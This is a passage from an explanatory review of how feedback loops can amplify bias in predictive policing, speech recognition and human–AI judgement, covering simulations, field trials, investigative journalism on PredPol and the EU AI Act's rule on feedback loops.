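Usaquén had the highest victimization rate in the city and the lowest reporting rate, so the model missed most of the district's hot spots. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with low reporting, a cell needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy to get onto the list.

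This study has no retraining loop. The model takes in new reports every day, but patrols never affect what residents report or what police discover. The errors persist because reporting is unequal, and nothing in the simulation could make them grow.

Akpinar and colleagues also tried dividing each cell's forecast by its district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the true number, but often selected the wrong cells within them. If ten crimes occur in a cell and each has a 13% chance of being reported, there is a 25% chance that the police hear of none, and dividing zero by 13% still gives zero. Correcting individual cells would require surveying hundreds of small areas separately.

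Wu and Frias-Martinez instead train a model to infer reporting rates from poverty, unemployment and other local characteristics. In tests on Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago, its predictions were fairer but less accurate. The model may be more accurate than these tests suggest, because correctly adding unreported crimes counts as an error when predictions are compared with police records. Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, use 1.8 million records from Mexico City to flag areas whose reporting patterns differ from those of similar areas. They do not treat a flag as proof of underreporting, but it could help a city decide where to survey victims.

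It is also unclear which groups lose from unequal reporting. Akpinar and colleagues cite a US study in which 44% of assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender were reported, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairs. Patrols based on reports could therefore be too frequent in some Black neighborhoods and too rare in others.

### Hot spots from random crime

In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) tested whether PredPol could create hot spots from data that had none. They scattered crimes at random over 1,600 cells with equal crime rates. Police had a baseline chance of about 30% of recording each crime, and a higher chance in cells with high forecasts, to represent extra patrols. A feedback loop was visible by day 10. By day 48, the cells had split into two groups, one with many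 recorded crimes and one with few.

Chapman and colleagues attribute the hot spots to the model, but none formed when they left out the feedback. The cells also did not separate when the background recording rate was higher and patrols added less. As Semsar and colleagues object, leaving out the feedback changed only the data entering the model, so this test cannot show that the model caused the hot spots.

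As described earlier, Semsar and colleagues also object that sending police only to the ten top-ranked regions would create hot spots whatever the model predicted. But Chapman and colleagues describe a graded rule, in which a cell gets no extra recording if its forecast is two standard deviations below the average and the maximum if it is two above.

A version of the objection still applies to this rule. Standard deviations measure differences relative to the spread of the forecasts, so the rule treats small and large differences alike. If two standard deviations equal only 0.1 crimes, a cell with a forecast of 10.1 gets the full boost while one with 9.9 gets none. The rule turns noise into unequal recording, and would probably do so even if a simple average replaced PredPol. Chapman and colleagues also tried more realistic data based on English police records, but it had too few crimes per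 cell to give a clear result.

### Changing one assumption at a time

*Bias in Algorithms* (2022), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), simulates policing in invented cities, with some settings taken from police data for Berlin, Madrid and Barcelona. The simulations vary the forecasting method, the reporting rate and the visibility of crime separately. In these simulations, a police visit makes detection of a crime five times as likely. The first set has two districts and redistributes patrols about once a week, either in proportion to recorded crime or with naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning classifier.

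| Conditions | Forecasting method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal crime, patrols start at 20:80 | Proportional | Patrols stay at 20:80 |
| Equal crime, patrols start at 20:80 | Naive Bayes | The second district has all patrols after about 40 weeks |
| Equal crime, patrols start at 50:50 | Naive Bayes | One district, determined by chance, gets all patrols |
| Unequal crime, little or no reporting | Proportional | Runaway feedback |

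The first two rows are the best evidence that the forecasting method matters. With crime and starting patrols unchanged, replacing a proportional rule with a classifier turned a persistent gap into runaway feedback. FRA attributes this to the classifier, which tends to overreact to small differences in its training data. In ten runs that started from an even split, each district ended up with all the patrols in five of them. This usually took well over a year, and in one run it took more than 400 weeks.

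Reporting could strengthen or weaken the loop. Equal reporting in both districts reduced it. When crime was nearly equal, a district that reported more than twice as much of it as the other could get most of the patrols, even if it had slightly less crime. With no reporting, patrols could end up where crime was easiest to see instead of where it was most common.

FRA also simulated 25 areas with a model based on PredPol's published formula. The areas with the highest forecasts got five times as many police as the others. When all areas had equal crime but five had more in the old records, the forecasts for those five rose during the first year and then leveled off. They probably leveled off because the five-to-one ratio was fixed, so an area already in the top group could not gain more police. In a version based on Berlin car thefts, the model still overestimated crime in the top areas after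 a year, even though the starting records were accurate.

The agency then tested ways to reduce the feedback. Higher reporting rates helped, as did *regularization*, which adds a mathematical penalty to keep forecasts from becoming extreme. FRA considers a combination of these with Ensign and colleagues' filter the most promising approach, but gives no figures for how much each helped. Cleaning up the historical data alone did little, perhaps because patrols keep adding new distortions. Regularization also has a limit, since it can make forecasts less extreme without identifying which district has more crime.

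### Three hundred days in Baltimore

Police used maps of past crime before programs like PredPol existed, so a feedback loop in PredPol does not by itself mean that the program made matters worse. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with *kernel density estimation* (KDE), a standard way to map hot spots that places a smooth bump on each past crime and adds up the bumps. One KDE map used the last month of records, and the other used at least a year of records.

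The simulations ran each method for 300 days from January 2019 on Baltimore's crime records. The eight scenarios combined 40 or 400 officers, a reporting rate of zero or 40%, and either all crimes or only aggravated assaults. Each officer in a neighborhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so on average one officer detected half of the crimes, two detected 75% and three detected 87.5%. Each method started with the city's actual crime records from before 2019, and the simulation then added only the crimes that officers detected or residents reported each day.

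On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. It also spread police most evenly across neighborhoods in six scenarios. The gap between Black and White neighborhoods in police numbers was smallest with PredPol in five scenarios, and the gap in police relative to crime was smallest with PredPol in six.

PredPol did worse over time. Inequality between neighborhoods grew in all eight scenarios with PredPol, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the long-history map. By the last day, the long-history map was the most accurate method in six scenarios. One likely reason is that PredPol gives recent crimes more weight, so it responds faster to what patrols have just found. The split of patrols in the urn model also changed more slowly when the department kept old records. But the simulation does not show which method would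 be fairer after several years.

The direction of the bias depended on the type of crime simulated. In simulations of aggravated assaults, PredPol sent a growing share of police to Black neighborhoods, but in simulations of all crimes, the share sent to White neighborhoods grew in most scenarios. Eight of the ten neighborhoods that PredPol most often over-policed in the all-crime simulations were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton.

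In runs that began with more police in Black neighborhoods, a trend toward White neighborhoods narrowed the racial gap. This could at first look like an improvement, but if the trend continued, the gap would reopen with more police in White neighborhoods. In every case where the gap narrowed, the trend ran toward a different group from the one that received more police at the start.

These results depend on treating the city's crime records as a complete list of crimes, so "over-policed" means that a neighborhood had more police than its recorded crime would justify. If Baltimore's police had historically recorded a larger share of the crime in Black neighborhoods than elsewhere, the simulation would treat that difference in recording as a difference in crime and understate over-policing in Black neighborhoods.

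The simulations used the same 40% reporting rate everywhere, so the problem in Bogotá could not arise in them. They also left out any deterrent effect of patrols. Because all eight scenarios fed detected crimes back into the forecasts, there was no run without feedback for comparison, and some of the trends could reflect ordinary changes in crime during 2019.

### Where the disagreements come from

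The studies differ most in how patrols change the records, from having no effect to making detection several times as likely.

| Study | Crime data | Effect of patrols on the records | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac, first test | Oakland drug records | None | Patrols return to places with many records |
| Lum and Isaac, second test | Oakland drug records | 20% more crime where police go | Forecasts become more concentrated |
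| Akpinar and colleagues | Simulated from a Bogotá survey | None | Patrols miss districts where few victims report |
| Chapman and colleagues | Mainly random crime | More recording where forecasts are above average | Hot spots form where crime is equal |
| FRA | Invented cities with some European settings | Detection is five times as likely | Small differences can grow, depending on the method |
| Semsar and colleagues | Baltimore crime records | Each officer detects half of the crimes nearby | PredPol starts fairer but becomes unequal faster |

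Semsar and colleagues attribute the errors in Bogotá to the data, because Akpinar and colleagues got similar results from PredPol's kind of model and from a simple moving average. Chapman and colleagues blame the model. Part of this dispute arises because "data" can mean either the records that exist before a program starts or the records added afterward. A loop can form without bias in the earlier records, since loops formed from random crime and from accurate records. But patrols must have some effect on the later records for a loop to form, and when Chapman and colleagues removed that effect, the hot spots disappeared. The forecasting method and the rule for placing patrols then determine how strongly the loop responds to the later records.

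The Oakland and Baltimore studies measure bias against different baselines, which may explain why they also seem to disagree about race. Lum and Isaac compared patrols with a survey-based estimate of drug use, while Semsar and colleagues compared them with police records. The Baltimore method would have counted the 200-fold concentration of drug arrests in Oakland as real crime, and the patrols that followed it would have looked much fairer. The studies also cover different crimes. Most drug records originate with the police, whereas Baltimore's full crime data include many offenses that victims report.

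Small amounts of bias may also be hard to see in a model's estimated parameters. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation by Brantingham, PredPol's co-founder, in which he added or removed up to 20% of recorded crimes. Adding 10% changed the parameters noticeably (by more than one standard deviation), while removals had to be larger to do so. But he did not simulate repeated deployments, so a bias too small to notice in the parameters could still grow through feedback.

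Researchers can find out which of these assumptions matters most by varying them all in a single simulator, as *FairSense* does. It repeats each combination of settings until the estimate of average unfairness is precise to within about 5%. A useful analysis of policing would include deterrence, which none of the simulations in the table allow for, and a realistic range for the number of records that an extra patrol adds. The 20% in Oakland and the fivefold increase in FRA's cities are both assumptions that only observations of actual patrols can replace.

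## Experiments with users and police patrols

The crime simulations and the model of departing users relied on assumptions about how many records an extra patrol adds and how many people leave because of bad service. Researchers have tested such responses with typists, police officers and volunteers, mostly for only one round of feedback.

### A keyboard for two dialects

Hashimoto and colleagues tried their method on autocomplete, which suggests the next word as someone types. They used tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard-American English, which earlier researchers had separated by estimating the writers' demographic group. They trained ten models, each on 366,361 tweets, to predict a word from the one before it. African-American English made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the training tweets. For each mixture, one model minimized average loss and the other used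 distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which gives more weight to high losses.

They then paid 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to copy ten tweets each by clicking on an on-screen keyboard. For each system, 50 workers copied tweets in African-American English and 50 copied tweets in Standard-American English. Afterward, the workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing.

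The researchers treated the share of "yes" answers as the retention rate, interpolated between the five mixtures, and fed the results into their model of arriving and departing users. In these estimates, DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the majority dialect. Workers' comments suggested they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference the training loss did not reflect.

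The experiment tested how the training data and method affect what people say about a system. But the researchers assigned the dialects, and a worker who copied tweets in African-American English may never write that way. The question about future use was about the worker's own writing, which could have been in the other dialect. Nobody left a service, and the researchers did not retrain any model on what the workers typed. They simulated the growth of the gap over time.

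That last step magnifies any error in the survey answers. In the retention model, raising retention from 70% to 85% halves the share of people who leave, which doubles the group's long-run size. If people were only half as likely to stay as their answers implied, retention would rise from 35% to 42.5%, and the group's long-run size would grow by only 13%.

The estimates are also noisy. With 50 workers per combination, a retention rate of 70% typically varies by about 6 points by chance, although interpolation smooths out some of this. It is unclear what the satisfaction score measures. The paper's appendix says workers were asked how happy they were with the paid task, but a figure caption suggests they were asked about the suggestions themselves.

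### Arrests in a Los Angeles trial

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, by Mohler, Short and colleagues, describes a real deployment with police officers from November 2011 to January 2013. In three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, the aftershock model behind PredPol and a human crime analyst each marked 20 boxes, about 500 feet on a side, as likely locations for crime. Officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random each day. They did not know there were two kinds of map, and supervisors encouraged them to spend their spare time in the boxes.

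*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day. The table adds up the paper's counts for the three divisions, after its adjustment for an unequal number of days in one division.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the whole divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black, Latino and White shares | 41%, 45%, 14% | 41%, 46%, 13% |
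| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black, Latino and White shares | 49%, 40%, 12% | 56%, 34%, 10% |

Across the divisions, the ethnic shares of arrests were almost identical, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.70). Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled, while total arrests hardly changed.

The evidence from inside the boxes is weaker than the evidence from whole divisions. The Black share of arrests there was 7 percentage points higher with the algorithm's map. This difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.40), but a rough calculation that ignores differences between divisions gives a plausible range from 2 points lower to 17 points higher. The number of Black people arrested in the boxes rose from 82 to 182. Arrests of minority residents can therefore increase greatly in the places the algorithm selects even if their share of arrests stays the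 same.

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to higher crime in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per reported crime fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the Foothill division and did not differ significantly in the other two. These ratios may be unreliable because the crime counts seem too high for the hours when officers were using the boxes. The arrest study counts 3,672 crimes of all types in the algorithm's boxes. Mohler and colleagues count only 81 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles there during deployment, although these types made up about 55% of reported crime. The larger figure probably includes crimes at other times. If it also includes incidents that officers discovered, extra patrols would have raised both the arrest and crime counts, and the ratio could stay level even if the patrols caused the increase in arrests.

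Arrests also made up only 1.6% of the department's roughly 1.5 million contacts with the public each year, according to figures that Brantingham and colleagues cite. The study has no data on stops or searches, and it cannot show whether arrests were biased on both kinds of day.

Brantingham and Mohler, two of the three authors, had a financial interest in the question. They co-founded PredPol, and three other researchers who worked on the original trial sat on its advisory board, according to the disclosure in Mohler and colleagues' paper. The acknowledgements in the June 2018 manuscript of the arrest study do not mention the company. The manuscript includes the arrest counts, so readers can check the main comparison.

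### Why the trial could not reveal a feedback loop

Each morning, the algorithm was re-estimated on the previous 365 days of crime reports, which included reports from both algorithm days and analyst days. If patrols on an algorithm day added records to a neighborhood, those records remained in the data the next day, when officers might be using the analyst's map. The Los Angeles analysts relied heavily on maps of the past week's crime, so the same records also influenced their patrol boxes. The trial could measure a map's effect on the day officers used it, but any distortion that built up in the records affected both arms.

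Mohler and colleagues suggest that future trials could leave buffer days between the two conditions or randomize by week. This would help separate the immediate effects of patrols, but both conditions would still share one archive.

The experiment also compared two ways of targeting patrols that could each create a loop. In the three divisions, between 47% and 60% of the analysts' boxes matched or touched a box that a simple map of recent crime would have picked. But the algorithm returned to the same places much more often. In the Southwest division, 97% of its boxes reappeared the next day and 62% were in use 30 days later, compared with 27% and 3% for the analyst. Persistent targeting gives feedback more opportunity to build up, but an accurate forecast would also target the same places persistently if crime stayed there.

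The forecasts used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Victims usually report these crimes, so extra patrols would probably add few records. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for forecasts based on arrests or on offenses where officers have more discretion. The trial was also short. When it ended in Foothill after 172 days, more than half of the algorithm's 365-day window still covered the period before the trial.

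One comparison in the trial bears on a single step of the loop. In Southwest, the researchers recorded where the algorithm would have sent officers on days when officers used the analyst's map instead. The algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of the target crimes on those days and 3.9% on days when officers patrolled them. Patrols therefore did not visibly increase recorded property crime, and may have deterred some of it. But the numbers are small, and by a rough calculation they are compatible with anything from a fall of about half to a rise of about a fifth.

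### Violent crime in Pittsburgh

Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, report a year-long experiment that began in November 2017. They divided each of Pittsburgh's six police zones into halves. Police received the predicted hot spots for one half, the researchers withheld those for the other, and the halves switched every week. Treated hot spots got about 13 patrols a week and untreated ones about two.

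Treated hot spots had 24 fewer serious violent crimes, a drop of 25%, which implies about 71 crimes compared with 95. They also had 25 fewer non-white victims, a drop of 40%. Only foot patrols had a statistically significant effect.

Police analysts counted arrests during the patrols and for 30 minutes afterwards. More than 24,000 patrols led to four arrests, two for minor drug offenses and two after emergency calls about domestic disturbances. Fitzpatrick and colleagues conclude that the program did not cause excessive arrests of minorities. Four arrests are too few for a meaningful comparison between ethnic groups, so the conclusion rests on the low total. The city's policy was also for officers to talk with residents and avoid aggressive enforcement. A department that used the same forecasts to crack down on minor offenses could get a very different result.

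The researchers chose violent crime as the target partly to limit feedback, since reports of robbery or assault depend less on whether police are nearby. The results suggest that the loop in this program would tend to correct itself, because patrols reduced recorded violent crime, which would lower later forecasts for the same places. As in Los Angeles, though, both arms shared one set of records. Each place also got patrols for no more than one week at a time, so one place's lead over others had little chance to build up.

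The program chose hot spots in a way that could weaken feedback in other cities. It picked half of them from a one-year average of past crime and half with a model that predicted temporary rises above that average. Over the year, the temporary hot spots covered 9% of the city, five times as much as the others, so police saw more of the city than they would have by patrolling only the places with the highest average crime.

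### People who learn a model's bias

A model can also change the people who will produce its next training data. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this by showing participants sets of 12 faces for half a second and asking whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

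The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers instead gave it accurate labels but switched 3% of them to "more sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they gave it random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it classified every set as "more sad", as the photograph-labeling model described earlier did with "woman".

A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets, each time seeing the network's answer after giving their own. Before this, they had said "more sad" 50% of the time. In their own first answers, that share rose to 51% in the first of six blocks and 61% in the last. Another group, which saw answers from human participants instead, showed no significant change. The answers influenced people, and so did what they believed about the source. The share of "more sad" answers rose to about 55% both when the researchers presented the network's answers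 as a person's and when they presented human answers as an AI's.

In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 percentage points raised their average error in that direction from 0.6 points to 2.7. An accurate algorithm reduced the size of their errors from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were about equally large.

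The experiment closest to everyday use involved the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced White men in 85% of its pictures of a "financial manager". Participants chose which of six people, each with a different combination of race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%. The researchers measured the effect immediately afterwards and do not know how long it lasts.

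Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they never retrained the network on the people it had influenced. In the face experiment, a bias of 3 points in people became 15 points in the network and 11 points in the second group by the end. Another round might have increased the bias further. Practice worked in the other direction, since participants working without the network lost most of their initial bias over time.

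Glickman and Sharot repeated the dots and profession experiments with new participants and got similar results. In a different laboratory, Allan, Azcona and colleagues ran four experiments in which 782 participants chose character traits to describe strangers from photographs (*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, 2025). Participants already tended to choose traits associated with the stranger's gender. Recommendations that followed gender stereotypes increased this tendency, and recommendations that contradicted them reversed it. The results were similar when the language model GPT-3.5 turned the traits into written descriptions.

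Allan and colleagues also conclude that stereotyped advice spreads more easily. In the first experiment, the bias in participants' choices was 37% as large as the bias in fully stereotyped recommendations, but only 21% as large when the recommendations went fully against stereotypes. These figures include participants' initial bias. An initial bias of 8% toward stereotypes would produce the same two figures if both kinds of advice moved people by 29%, so the figures are not clear evidence that stereotyped advice is more persuasive.

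Participants could see the advice while choosing, unlike in the face experiment, so some may have followed it without changing their own views. The researchers had also prepared the advice beforehand, and no model learned from the answers. They did publish their data. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) says that fewer than 10% of the papers he has read in this field do so.

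### A trial that could detect amplification

To detect amplification, researchers would need to keep the data of the trial's two arms separate, so that each arm's model trains only on data its own decisions helped to produce. They would also have to break the feedback loop in one arm, run the trial for many rounds, and measure the ground truth in a way that the models' decisions cannot affect.

A company could randomly divide new users of a speech recognizer among 20 separate copies. Ten copies would retrain on recordings from the users who stayed. The other ten would retrain on the same amount of data, but with each accent kept at its starting share, using paid recordings to replace those of users who left. The company would record who actually left instead of asking users whether they planned to leave. A fixed panel of paid speakers would test every copy in each round, since otherwise a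 copy could appear to improve just because its worst-served users had left.

If the gap between accents grew faster in the first ten copies than in the other ten, feedback would be the likely cause. The trial would have 20 independent observations, no matter how many people took part, because everyone using a copy shares its model.

The number of rounds matters because amplification starts slowly. In the first section's examples, the gap that levels off and the gap that grows without limit are almost equal after two rounds, but after ten they would be about 16.5 and 25.9 points.

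A laboratory version could extend Glickman and Sharot's face task, where the correct answers are known. After each round, the researchers would retrain the network on the latest participants' answers and show its output to new people. In the comparison arm, the network would keep learning from the first group's answers. With 50 people per round, ten rounds and ten chains in each of the two arms, this would take 10,000 participants, about seven times as many as in all of Glickman and Sharot's experiments combined.

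For policing, the trial would have to randomize areas instead of days. Each area would have its own forecast, trained only on its own records. Half of the forecasts would use both residents' reports and incidents that patrols discovered, and the other half would use only the reports. The areas would need the same number of patrols and would have to be far enough apart that officers in one did not affect crime in another. With a 365-day training window, it would take a year for all the training data to come from the trial, so the trial should probably last two or three years.

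Repeated surveys of crime victims could provide the independent measure, although small surveys are imprecise. If 15% of residents had been victims, a survey of 500 people would typically give an estimate between 12% and 18%. For drug offenses, which have no victim to survey, the department could send a few patrols to randomly chosen places and keep their discoveries out of the forecasts. There would be evidence of amplification if patrols became more concentrated over time than these measures could justify, and more so in the areas where discoveries entered the forecasts.

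Such a trial could harm residents if it introduced a feedback loop where none existed. A department that already uses discovered incidents in its forecasts could avoid this by removing them in half of its areas. It could also start with a simpler test, sending extra patrols to randomly selected places and counting reported and discovered incidents separately. This would measure how much extra patrols increase the number of discovered incidents, which had to be assumed in the simulations.

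## What is known from systems in use

Companies and police departments have retrained models for years without a comparison group. An auditor can use their records to show that a system treats groups differently. To show that retraining widened the gap, the auditor would also need measurements from before and after an update, evidence that the system's own decisions had changed the new data, and a measure of the truth that those decisions could not affect. In policing, where journalists and lawyers have examined actual predictions and records, there is good evidence of a gap but little of this additional evidence.

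### Predictions for 38 police departments

In 2021 The Markup, a US news organization that investigates technology, published an analysis of predictions that PredPol had produced for its customers. The company had left them on an unsecured cloud server, where reporters at Gizmodo found them. The analysis covers 5.9 million predictions for 38 cities and counties between February 2018 and January 2021. Each prediction marked a 500-by-500-foot box for officers to patrol during a particular shift.

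The reporters counted the predictions in each census block group, an area that usually has 600 to 3,000 residents. They compared the 5% of block groups that had the most predictions to the jurisdiction as a whole.

| Group | Jurisdictions, out of 38, where its share was higher in the most-targeted areas |
|---|---|
| Black or Latino residents | 32 |
| Black residents | 25 |
| Latino residents | 21 |
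| Asian residents | 13 |
| White residents | 8 |
| Households earning less than $45,000 | 27 |
| Households earning more than $200,000 | 8 |

The difference was large in some places, such as Salisbury, Maryland, where the typical block group was about 26% Black and the most-targeted ones were at least 51% Black. The pattern was weaker across all block groups, with a median correlation of 0.16 between the number of predictions and the Black share of residents, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For White residents, the median correlation was −0.26. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the general trend, in some cases because the prediction boxes covered shopping-center parking lots in affluent areas.

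PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data erroneous and incomplete. He pointed out that the files for at least 20 departments included test reports the company had generated after those departments stopped using the software. The reporters had already confirmed the dates of use and discarded predictions outside them. MacDonald also said that the software had no information about race, and that some areas got more predictions because their residents reported more crime.

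That explanation may be correct, but the reporters could not test it because they had no measure of crime other than what people reported. Even if correct, it would not make the predictions fair. The Markup's later article *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites a federal report in which only 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police, and White victims were less likely to do so than Black or Hispanic victims. Forecasts based on reports would then send too few patrols to White neighborhoods, even without feedback or officer bias.

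The company had known about unequal targeting since at least 2018. One of its founders led a study which found that, in Indianapolis, the algorithm would have sent two to four times as many patrols to Latino residents as to White residents, and 1.5 to 2.5 times as many to Black residents. The researchers also found a way to reduce the difference, but it made the algorithm somewhat less accurate. MacDonald said the company did not adopt this method because it would have reduced protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims.

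The Markup added up each department's predictions over the whole period, so its results show the size of the gap but not whether it grew. Each prediction has a date, however, and the predictions for eight of the jurisdictions cover almost three years, so a researcher could check whether the boxes became more concentrated over time. An increase could come from a feedback loop or from crime itself becoming more concentrated. A flat trend would not rule out a loop, because in a department that adopted the program early, the loop might have leveled off before 2018.

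The risk of a feedback loop also depends on the type of crime. Drug offenses and others that leave much to an officer's discretion are the most likely to create one, and MacDonald said PredPol told departments not to include them. Some departments included them anyway, including Piscataway, New Jersey, which received nearly 9,600 predictions for drug-related offenses.

### Whether officers went where the program sent them

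A prediction can change the next round of records only if it changes where officers go. The Markup made more than 100 public records requests, partly to find out whether PredPol's predictions changed where officers went. Nearly every department refused to provide logs of officers' visits to the predicted areas. Eleven provided arrest data, which showed the same arrest rate in predicted areas on days with a prediction as on days without one. Officers may have ignored the predictions, or their visits may have led to few arrests. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most locations, but more than an hour at some.

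Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied visit logs for a longer period. Between February and December 2018, the program made 23,760 predictions for the city. Officers were in the predicted box at the predicted time for 129 of them, or about 0.5%. The department said even those visits were coincidences, because it had rarely, if ever, used the program to direct patrols. The program therefore could not have created a feedback loop in Plainfield, however biased its forecasts were.

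The lack of patrols made Plainfield a good place to check the program's accuracy. When officers respond to a prediction and no crime happens, the prediction may have been wrong or the patrol may have deterred the crime. The reporters excluded the 129 predictions and checked whether the rest matched crimes of the predicted type, at the predicted place and time.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
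|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes reported in the city | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that matched a prediction | 20 | 8 |
| Share of predictions that were correct | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The bottom row makes the program look worse than it was. Even if every robbery and assault had fallen into exactly one predicted box, only 2.4% of the predictions would have been correct, because predictions far outnumbered crimes. A fairer measure is the share of crimes that the program predicted, which was 14% for robbery and assault and 7% for burglary. These are still poor results for a city that received 80 predictions a day. The reporters judged the program slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but they did not compare it with a simple map of past crimes, which a department would probably use instead.

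They also checked the predictions that did coincide with a patrol, to see whether the presence of officers led to more recorded crime. None of the 44 such predictions for robbery and assault, or the 37 for burglary, had a matching report. This means little, because at the success rates in the table one would expect only about 0.25 matching reports in the first group and almost none in the second.

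Plainfield may be unusual. The police department in Decatur, Georgia, told The Markup that the software helped it decide where to patrol. A feedback loop is possible in a department that uses the software this way, but the reporters had no visit logs from Decatur.

### Records from unlawful policing

The simulations in earlier sections mostly began with honest records. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive tools around the time courts or government investigators found corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing there. In nine of them, records from the period of misconduct were available to train or inform the tools. The evidence was inconclusive for the other four.

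Police records may be available to a predictive system without being used in it. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy about the tools makes it hard to trace which records influenced which predictions. In Maricopa County, Arizona, a court found that the sheriff's office had made unconstitutional traffic stops of Latino drivers. There is no evidence that the office had its own predictive tool. But the city of Mesa, within the county, signed a contract with PredPol and belonged to a data-sharing platform that included the sheriff's records. It is unknown whether any of those records reached PredPol.

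Crime forecasts in New Orleans may well have drawn on records shaped by unlawful policing. Federal investigators documented unlawful stops and arrests and unreliable records in the city's police department. In 2012 the city began using software from the data company Palantir, partly to forecast crime. Officials' presentations list police reports and cards from street encounters among the software's data sources. Richardson and colleagues found no indication that anyone had cleaned the records first.

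False records can also distort where patrols go. In New York, according to accounts that Richardson and colleagues cite, some officers planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas, while some precinct commanders persuaded victims of serious crimes not to file complaints. The false arrests would attract patrols to a neighborhood, and the missing complaints would keep them away. Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offenses between 2005 and 2012, although there is no evidence that PredPol used those records.

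The clearest case is Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored people instead of places. It estimated how likely someone was to be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. By 2017 it covered 398,684 people, including 56% of the city's Black men under 30. Most of its inputs came from arrests, not convictions, so they reflected years of policing that federal investigators had found unconstitutional.

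The RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated an early version of the Chicago police list. In the year after being listed, people were 50% more likely than similar people to have a contact card, the form that Chicago officers fill out after a street stop. According to Richardson and colleagues' summary of the evaluation, listing also affected arrests, but the extra contacts did not explain that effect. The list did not reduce gun violence.

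Prior arrests raised a person's score, so this is evidence for two links of a loop, from the list to arrests and from arrests to the score. It is not evidence of amplification, because showing that would require following the same people through several versions of the list and comparing their scores with what they would have been without the extra arrests.

### Products that people can stop using

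Speech recognition at least has a record of group error rates over time. In the comparison by Metzger and colleagues described in the first section, the gaps between accents mostly persisted. They did not find the steady widening that runaway feedback would have produced. A weaker feedback loop could still exist, because better methods and larger datasets might have offset its effect. The comparison also does not follow one product through its updates.

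Liang and Wassink's survey of dialect speakers and the music platform's logs suggest that some badly served users may leave, but this evidence is no stronger than the evidence above. Neither study measured whether a later model served the remaining members of the group worse.

A company that has kept its old models and recordings could go further by measuring the percentage-point gap in error rates between two accents with both the old and the new model.

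| | First-year users | Third-year users |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 7 |
| New model | 14 | 10 |

Ordinary monitoring would compare the old model on first-year users with the new model on third-year users, and would show an unchanged gap of 10 points. When both models are tested on the same first-year recordings, the gap grows from 10 points to 14. This growth doesn't show up in ordinary monitoring because the speakers for whom the service worked worst have left.

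Even the full table, whose numbers are invented, would not prove that feedback was responsible, because the new model may differ from the old one in design as well as data. To separate the two effects, the company would have to train the new design on the original mix of accents. If the gap on first-year recordings then fell back to about 10, the change in data would be the likely cause.

Such an audit is harder in lending, hiring and health care. A lender could run an old and a new credit model on the same applicants, but it would not know whether the applicants it had rejected would have repaid. If doctors act on a correct warning and prevent an emergency, the warning will look wrong in the records. An organization's staff, rules and customers also tend to change while it updates a model. Outsiders can rarely separate the effects of these changes, because they would need every version of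 the model, the data behind each one and the group each person belongs to. The Markup had difficulty obtaining even simple logs from public agencies, which suggests that getting such material from private companies would be much harder.

### The European Union's rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of certain systems to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Developers must also take appropriate measures against any loops that remain.

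The rule applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, and not to ordinary dictation programs or music recommenders. The system must also "continue to learn" after its release. A credit model that updates itself after every repayment clearly meets this condition. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a model that the developer retrains once a year and releases as a new version, although the feedback could be just as strong.

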